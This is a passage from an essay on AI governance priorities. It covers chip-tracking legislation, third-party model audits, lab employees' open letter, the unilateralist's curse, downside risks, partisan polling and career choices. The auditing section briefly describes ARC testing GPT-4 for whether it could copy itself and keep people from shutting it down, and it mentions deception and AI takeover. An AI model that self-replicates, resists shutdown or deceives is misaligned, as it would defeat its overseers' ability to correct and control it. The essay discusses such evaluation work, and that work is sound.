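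How much tracking would achieve is less clear. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen assess it in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They conclude that pings backed up by physical inspections are the best available method, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They expect tracking to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but think it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

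In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) identifies a simple problem with the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It allows "periodic" inspections, and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move its smuggled chips first. Rehman has no legal training, but this objection doesn't require any. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements. If Congress passes it this December, they might not arrive until the end of 2027, which is late if the shorter AI timelines forecast in 2026 are right.

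The bill also does only part of what the survey's respondents wanted. It covers only chips that leave the US, although several leading developers are American. And a chip's location doesn't show whether anyone is using it to train a dangerous system.

Congress has also tied tracking to much more contentious measures. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, his was the last approval needed to attach them. The bills are the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at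 least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

The worked example of Aird's method scored chip tracking and export controls separately, but members of Congress have to vote on them together. Chip tracking might one day have reassured both sides of a treaty, but in this package it would be introduced as part of a campaign against one of them. The controls might still help. According to Muehlhauser, restrictions on chip-making equipment help keep the world's supply chain unified, and governments can later attach safety rules to a unified chain. The score in the example depended on whether China would accept rules imposed in this way, which is still an open question.

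### Outside testing

Righetti asked whether the test of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, was an example of third-party auditing, and Aird said it was. OpenAI had given ARC access to the model, and ARC's evaluators tested whether it could copy itself and keep people from shutting it down. Aird was very happy that this had happened.

An auditor can test a model's capability, such as whether it could deceive people if it tried, or its alignment, such as whether it would try. An auditor might instead examine the company, for example to see whether its board could legally refuse to launch a profitable but dangerous product. ARC tested only capability, which is probably the easiest of these to measure. A model that can't copy itself is fairly safe in that respect whatever its aims are, but that reassurance doesn't extend to a later model that can.

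*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, also found overwhelming support for third-party model audits among 51 experts, some of whom worked at the labs that auditors would be checking. The team had invited 92 people and asked how far they agreed with 50 statements about what labs should do, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Because it included lab staff, the survey is a useful check on Aird and Räuker's narrower sample, but it doesn't show that the companies would accept binding audits.

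ARC's evaluation team later became METR, whose estimate of Anthropic's pace of progress now shapes the main timeline forecasts. Outside evaluators therefore have more influence than they did in 2023, but they still depend heavily on companies for access, which makes it harder for them to report bad news. Amodei's testing law is still a proposal, and the Paris Call leaves companies plenty of discretion.

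### Concern inside the labs

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, is the clearest sign of progress on the survey's second goal, belief in the risk among people at top labs. The signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what most employees think. The letter also asks for the means to slow down, which is easier to endorse than slowing down now.

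Tim Fist and Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, examined the claims behind the letter. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they reported finding evidence for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but thought it less clear how much this would speed up AI capabilities.

It is hard to say how much grants contributed to the change. AI systems improved enormously between the survey and the letter, and the people who build them could see this. Aird had predicted that the danger would become obvious to more people. If that mainly explains the change, respondents were right that belief inside the labs matters, but another $5 million a year spent on it would probably achieve less today than in 2022.

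### Choosing goals or carrying them out?

Rethink Priorities later commissioned another look at the field from Michael Dickens, who spent three months on it and gives his own views. Like Aird, he thinks misaligned AI could cause human extinction. But he decided not to spend much time on working out which policies are best, because he thinks many would help and too few people are promoting any of them. He cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Research is also slow to produce benefits, and he doubts the field has time to keep studying until it agrees.

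Two of Dickens's four top projects, talking to policymakers about existential risk and drafting legislation to reduce it, follow from this. Aird would have recognised the direction, since the survey respondents' enthusiasm for advocacy inside labs and governments had surprised him. Dickens goes further, and his case has become stronger as forecast timelines have shortened.

He also treats most policy ideas as independent of each other, and says safety testing, on-chip monitoring and export controls could all go into one bill. The December defence package shows that Congress can combine some of them, but they may not all help. If export controls make a treaty less likely, an effective advocate for them does more damage than an ineffective one. Dickens replies to the worry about bad laws in general that legislators can amend them, and that weak regulation has led to stronger regulation more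 often than not, though he found examples of both in a brief review. This reply works better for a weak law than for one that angers a rival power, because repealing the law may not repair the relationship.

In his other two projects, he would press developers to train language models to be friendlier to animals, and would develop plans for animal welfare after transformative AI arrives. He supposes that AI aligned with humans has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them, while the problem gets less than 5% of the resources that go to AI safety. Aird and Räuker asked only about goals for reducing extreme AI risk, so their survey neither supports nor undermines his argument. The argument shows that the problem is neglected, but comparing it with extinction also requires judging how bad each outcome would be and how far money could change it.

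Not everyone agrees that the field now knows enough to concentrate on advocacy. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Nick Marsh calls near-term AI policy confusing apart from two recommendations. Marsh finds that some proposals look great at first but fail when their effects are traced through a detailed scenario. Muehlhauser described a similar difficulty in 2021.

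## Checking an action for harm and choosing a role

Someone can choose a goal that most specialists like and still pursue it badly. In the Hear This Idea interview, Righetti raised the most general form of this worry, that it is so hard to know whether work on AI risk helps or hurts that a sensible person should leave it alone. Aird thought something close to this was very important, but called the objection as stated "very stupid". Someone who works close to the people who build or regulate AI has reason to take care, because they can make the risk worse in a way that an optometrist hardly can. But a person who thinks the problem is among the most important in the world, and doesn't know what would help, has better options than walking away. They could move to pandemics or nuclear war, where it may be clearer what to do, or do research until they know more. Aird guessed that people had spent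 only about 200 person-years working out what is good for the long-term future, which is far too little to conclude that it can't be done.

Righetti then asked whether more thinking leads to better answers in such a messy field. Aird said it would be strange if careful research did no good at all, but he left open how much it helps. He also admitted that he leads a research team.

Aird also makes grants, and many of the projects he looked at could easily have done net harm. He wasn't sure why, but wondered whether a random change is more likely to hurt than to help if things will probably go well anyway. This is true of an action that makes the outcome random. Replacing the existing odds with a coin toss would look harmful to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, but helpful to someone who puts it at 80%. It isn't true of a small push in an unknown direction, which is as likely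 to help as to hurt whatever the odds were. Aird also made a simpler argument, which seems better, that even if only one careless action in five does harm, it is well worth thinking hard first.

### Seven ways to do harm

Aird kept a list of downside risks, because he so often found himself explaining them:

1. Locking in a bad policy, in a government or a company, that is then hard to replace.
2. Spreading an information hazard, which is true information that does harm when it gets out, such as the code for a dangerous AI system.
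3. Speeding up risky research in some other way, for example by running a machine-learning boot camp for safety researchers whose graduates go off and build more powerful AI.
4. Making an idea, a policy or a community partisan.
5. Making a bad first impression on people who matter, by seeming arrogant, apocalyptic or ill-informed.
6. Letting a poor framing take hold, such as the idea that the main danger is Chinese misuse of AI.
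7. Attracting so many people with slightly different aims that those with the best ideas lose influence.

He was uneasy about the last of these because it can sound tribal, and he generally wanted more people to join. Righetti noticed that most of the list concerns things that are hard to undo. A bad talk does little harm if ten people hear it and forget it within three months, but if one of them starts a company because of it, the company keeps going. Research is safer in this respect because a researcher can see the result before deciding who to show it to.

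Aird thought the more common kind of information hazard in AI governance was an attention hazard, an idea that is already public but becomes more dangerous as more people take it seriously. The usual argument for worrying about AI contains one, because explaining why advanced AI could be catastrophic requires explaining how powerful it could be. If a speaker leaves that out, a sensible listener finds the argument weak and may dismiss the people making it, but a listener who hears it may want the power. Aird imagined 50 entrepreneurs who hear the argument and decide against starting an AI company, and two others who decide that they have to build AI safely. Those two would speed up development and also make coordination harder, since one to three developers at the frontier could plausibly agree on a pact and check that everyone keeps it, but 20 probably couldn't.

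Aird worried least about staff at the top labs, who already knew all this, and most about governments and successful entrepreneurs from other industries. The hazard is probably much smaller now. Goddard reported in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll in September saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Nearly all governments and investors must know by now that AI may become very powerful.

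### When ten people can each act alone

Aird's two entrepreneurs are an example of the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take a harmful action alone, the person who most overrates it is likely to take it, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) mentions Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same.

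In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly approving a bad action, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose ten people judge an action whose true value is one unit below zero, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person approves only if they overestimate the action's value by more than one unit, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all ten correctly reject it is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one person goes ahead. If they average their estimates first, the standard deviation of the error falls to 1/√10, or about 0.32. They would then approve only if the average were more than three standard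 deviations too high, which has a probability below 0.1%. With a majority vote, the chance of approval is about 0.2%.

The example relies on independent errors. If all ten had read the same essay and made exactly the same mistake, averaging would leave the chance of approval at 16%. Errors among people in AI governance are somewhere in between, so it helps to ask someone from outside the usual circle. Aird recommended talking to others who could take the same action, and to people who worry a lot, including some who had stayed out of policy for fear of doing damage.

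Sometimes a person can't ask others because the conversation would give away the dangerous information. Bostrom and colleagues propose a higher bar for acting in such cases. For example, if good and bad actions are equally common, and their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them, then each of four people who could act should go ahead only if their own estimate of the action's value is at least one unit above zero.

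The curse can also prevent good actions when any one person can block them. If the action in the example were worth one unit, and a single objection could stop it, there would be an 82% chance that someone stopped it. Aird's advice to consult worriers therefore works only if the person asking weighs the worriers' objections along with everyone else's views, rather than giving each worrier a veto.

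### What caution costs

Aird granted that if everyone who has heard of the curse steps back, less cautious people will be left making policy. Waiting also uses up time that slow projects such as treaties need. And people learn by acting. A researcher could spend years studying whether an idea would work and never discover that officials wouldn't consider it. An early attempt to persuade them would have shown this.

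For these reasons he wanted a decent share of the community's effort to go into action, and he didn't want to tell everyone to slow down. He would have liked people drawn to policy to be a bit more careful on average, but he thought some people, often researchers, were already too careful. Righetti saw this excess caution in himself. He disliked the idea of personally doing harm so much that he might want to be more than 80% sure before acting, even where the world would be better off if he took the chance.

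One way to act without committing to much is to prepare to act later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while spending almost any amount on becoming able to regulate it well. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation. They want developers to report safety information to the government, and they want legal protection for employees who disclose dangers, more outside evaluation of models, and far more technical experts in public service. Some of these measures would put almost no burden on companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

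Winter and Bullock's best example of a premature rule is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, legislators would have needed another one to correct the threshold.

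This is a good answer to Aird's worry about locking in bad policies, but it takes time. Winter and Bullock themselves assume that governments need years to build this sort of capacity. If AI overtakes the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, a government that starts hiring today may not be ready. Waiting can also close off options, because a government can't recall a model once thieves have copied it, whereas it can repeal a premature law, though with some drawbacks. Bullock (2026) accepts that the approach doesn't go far enough for someone who is confident that strict rules are worth their drawbacks, but he thinks that person should still prefer it to the status quo. That seems right, as long as nobody uses preparation as a reason to delay a decision that is already clear.

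### The case for campaigning in public

Winter and Bullock argue that neither a treaty banning frontier AI development nor a moratorium on building data centres has a realistic chance of becoming law soon. A campaigner could reply that this depends partly on what voters demand, and that politicians won't hear those demands if specialists only give advice in private.

There is also a moral argument for public campaigning. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when three agents could do something that affects millions of people, it may be right to count the votes of the millions. They use this to defend Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. His colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, but many outsiders might have voted for it. Building superhuman AI also affects everyone, but the developers could do it without anyone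 else's agreement. If everyone affected should get a vote, public campaigning is one of the few ways for the rest of us to outvote the developers.

The midterm elections of November 2026 gave campaigners some encouragement. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $44.4 million of spending by super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates) that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds, and $27.9 million by those on the industry's side. Two of the populist groups targeted 11 candidates between them, and all 11 lost. Of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 40 went against the industry.

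These results are weaker evidence than they look. Control of Congress changed hands in the same election, so some of the 11 might have lost anyway, and a person who votes against a nearby data centre may have no opinion about human extinction. Campaigning probably does the most good where voters already agree and politicians lag behind, as on safety testing. Using it to settle technical details is riskier, because turning a slogan into law can produce a bad law.

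### Has AI become partisan?

Aird thought that once an issue becomes associated with one party, many of the other party's supporters turn against it and the debate gets much worse. He guessed that AI risk would end up being seen as left-wing, mainly because the people talking about it were disproportionately young and left-leaning. But he was very unsure, and thought different parts of the issue might become associated with different sides.

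American voters have not split much along party lines over AI regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, with majorities among Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who think so at 64%. Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

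Pollsters also disagreed about which party voters prefer on AI. In mid-September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, described a New York Times/Siena poll that put Republicans slightly ahead. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

Politicians have moved further apart. In September, Winsor (2026) wrote in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* that neither party had claimed the issue, although Democratic strategists wanted theirs to. By the end of October, Democrats were making anxiety about AI a campaign theme for 2028, according to Mills and Curi (2026) in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*. Voters do divide over China. Respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether it is acceptable to slow down if the US might fall behind, and Trump's voters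 were especially keen to stay ahead. Testing has support on both sides but slowing down is much more contentious, so Aird's suggestion that the issue would split into separate questions looks better than his guess that all of it would become a left-wing cause.

A deeper partisan split would make AI laws harder to pass. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, as Franzen reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026), but Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, notes that Trump can veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so until January 2029 an AI law will need either Trump's consent or a lot of Republican votes. If the shorter forecasts are right, many of the important decisions will come before then. An advocate who wins over Democrats by making AI safety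 an anti-Trump cause could easily end up with no law.

### From a list of goals to a job

Aird advises people to narrow the field to roughly the best 30 broad goals in AI governance, then choose among those mainly by personal fit, meaning how well their skills, circumstances and motivation suit the work. Narrowing comes first because being better at writing one bill than another is not a good reason to choose between speeding AI up and making it safe. Within the top group, specialists disagree enough about the ranking that a large difference in fit will usually outweigh it. For example, if a goal is worth 30% less than the best one but a person would be twice as good at it, they would achieve 40% more by pursuing it (0.7 × 2 = 1.4).

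A person's fit for a role depends partly on their nationality. Aird, who is British and Australian, was badly placed for a job in American national security. Someone living in India might be able to do work there that a foreign foundation would struggle to fund.

Aird worried that people would build their list around whatever they were already doing. He suggested they spend at least 15 minutes imagining that all their current projects had stopped but they still had their skills and knowledge, and asking what the problem most needs. He also suggested reasoning forwards from what they can do now. Undergraduates who have spent half a degree on one subject tend to think of it as their expertise, but they could reach the same level in another within three years, and probably faster. A 50-year-old who leads a field has much more to lose by switching.

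Righetti thought that a gradual move between fields would be less frightening. Aird was sceptical, because time is short and a job halfway between two fields may not be especially useful to either. He recommended keeping the old job while applying for many roles, going to conferences and trying small projects at weekends, then switching completely once there is something safe to switch to. He advised against relying on reading alone, partly because much of the field's work isn't public.

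Many people start a PhD because they can't think what else to do. Aird thought some people should get one, but wanted them to treat the four years it takes as a big drawback. It is a bigger drawback now, because a student who starts in 2027 would finish in 2031, later than both the date he was planning around and the AI Futures Project's forecast. A PhD is still reasonable for someone who puts substantial weight on later dates, or who can do useful research along the way.

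He also told people not to chase every policy window, like children playing football who all run after the ball and leave nobody in position when it arrives. A funder can move money to a new opening fairly easily, but a person gets much better at a job over four years and loses a lot of that progress by changing subject every year. Aird wanted people to become world-class at perhaps 50 different things between them before crunch time. There may no longer be four years for that, so someone starting today should probably choose a narrow subject they can learn well in one year, such as how to verify the location of AI chips, and stick with it.

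### The graduate who studied recommendation algorithms

Righetti asked whether someone with a master's thesis on Facebook's recommendation algorithms and three months for an internship should work on one of Aird's top ten questions or on the overlap between AI risk and what they already know. Aird said the thesis subject was close enough that there was a good chance they should build on it, but they should look at the wider list before deciding.

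Third-party auditing would be a promising option for that list, because someone who has studied a company's algorithm may already know something about testing systems that other people control. Another is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, which Aird said could help prevent both toxic speech and an AI takeover. Research on AI persuasion would be closer to the thesis. Aird didn't think toxic speech or online polarisation was itself a main route to an AI takeover, but he suggested that AI persuasion tools, a vaguely related problem, might be one.

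If the graduate started from a blank page, they might reach a different answer. For someone who writes well and enjoys politics, a job with a legislator could be better than any of these options. The graduate could spend the summer on an auditing project while applying for policy jobs, and see which goes better. It would be a mistake to move the thesis one step closer to existential risk and never consider anything else.

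### A larger and more crowded field

Aird encouraged newcomers partly because the field was so small. He estimated that about 100 people worked on AI governance and 300 on technical safety out of concern for existential risk. Few of them had gone into great depth, so he thought a newcomer could quickly reach the frontier of some topic, as he had.

By 2025, roughly 600 people worked in technical safety and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical group had doubled. The non-technical group appears to have grown fivefold, but this exaggerates its growth because the 500 include about 50 people at the European AI Office, many of whom may not focus on existential risk. Both totals are small, though they leave out people who do relevant work at universities and companies without calling it AI safety. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts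 Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Competition for places seems to have grown much faster than the field. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its research fellowships in 2025, up from 638 in 2024, while its staff grew from 20 to 28, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. With a hypothetical 30 places each year, the acceptance rate would have fallen from 4.7% to 0.5%. LawAI may not be typical, and many applicants probably applied to several organisations, so the number of serious candidates has surely grown less than the number of applications.

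Aird's advice to apply widely and keep a job in the meantime is therefore even better now than in 2023. His hope that a capable beginner would quickly find a place is less realistic now. Getting a place also does less good than it used to, because the runner-up would often have done the work nearly as well.

Winter and Bullock write that the US and the EU are struggling to fill important AI posts, partly because private employers can pay many times more. LawAI puts the yearly budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models, at roughly $10 million. Many of the government posts need deep technical knowledge, so they won't go to most of the people who applied for a LawAI fellowship. But someone who has that knowledge and can accept the salary would probably make more difference in one of these posts than in a fellowship with many good candidates.
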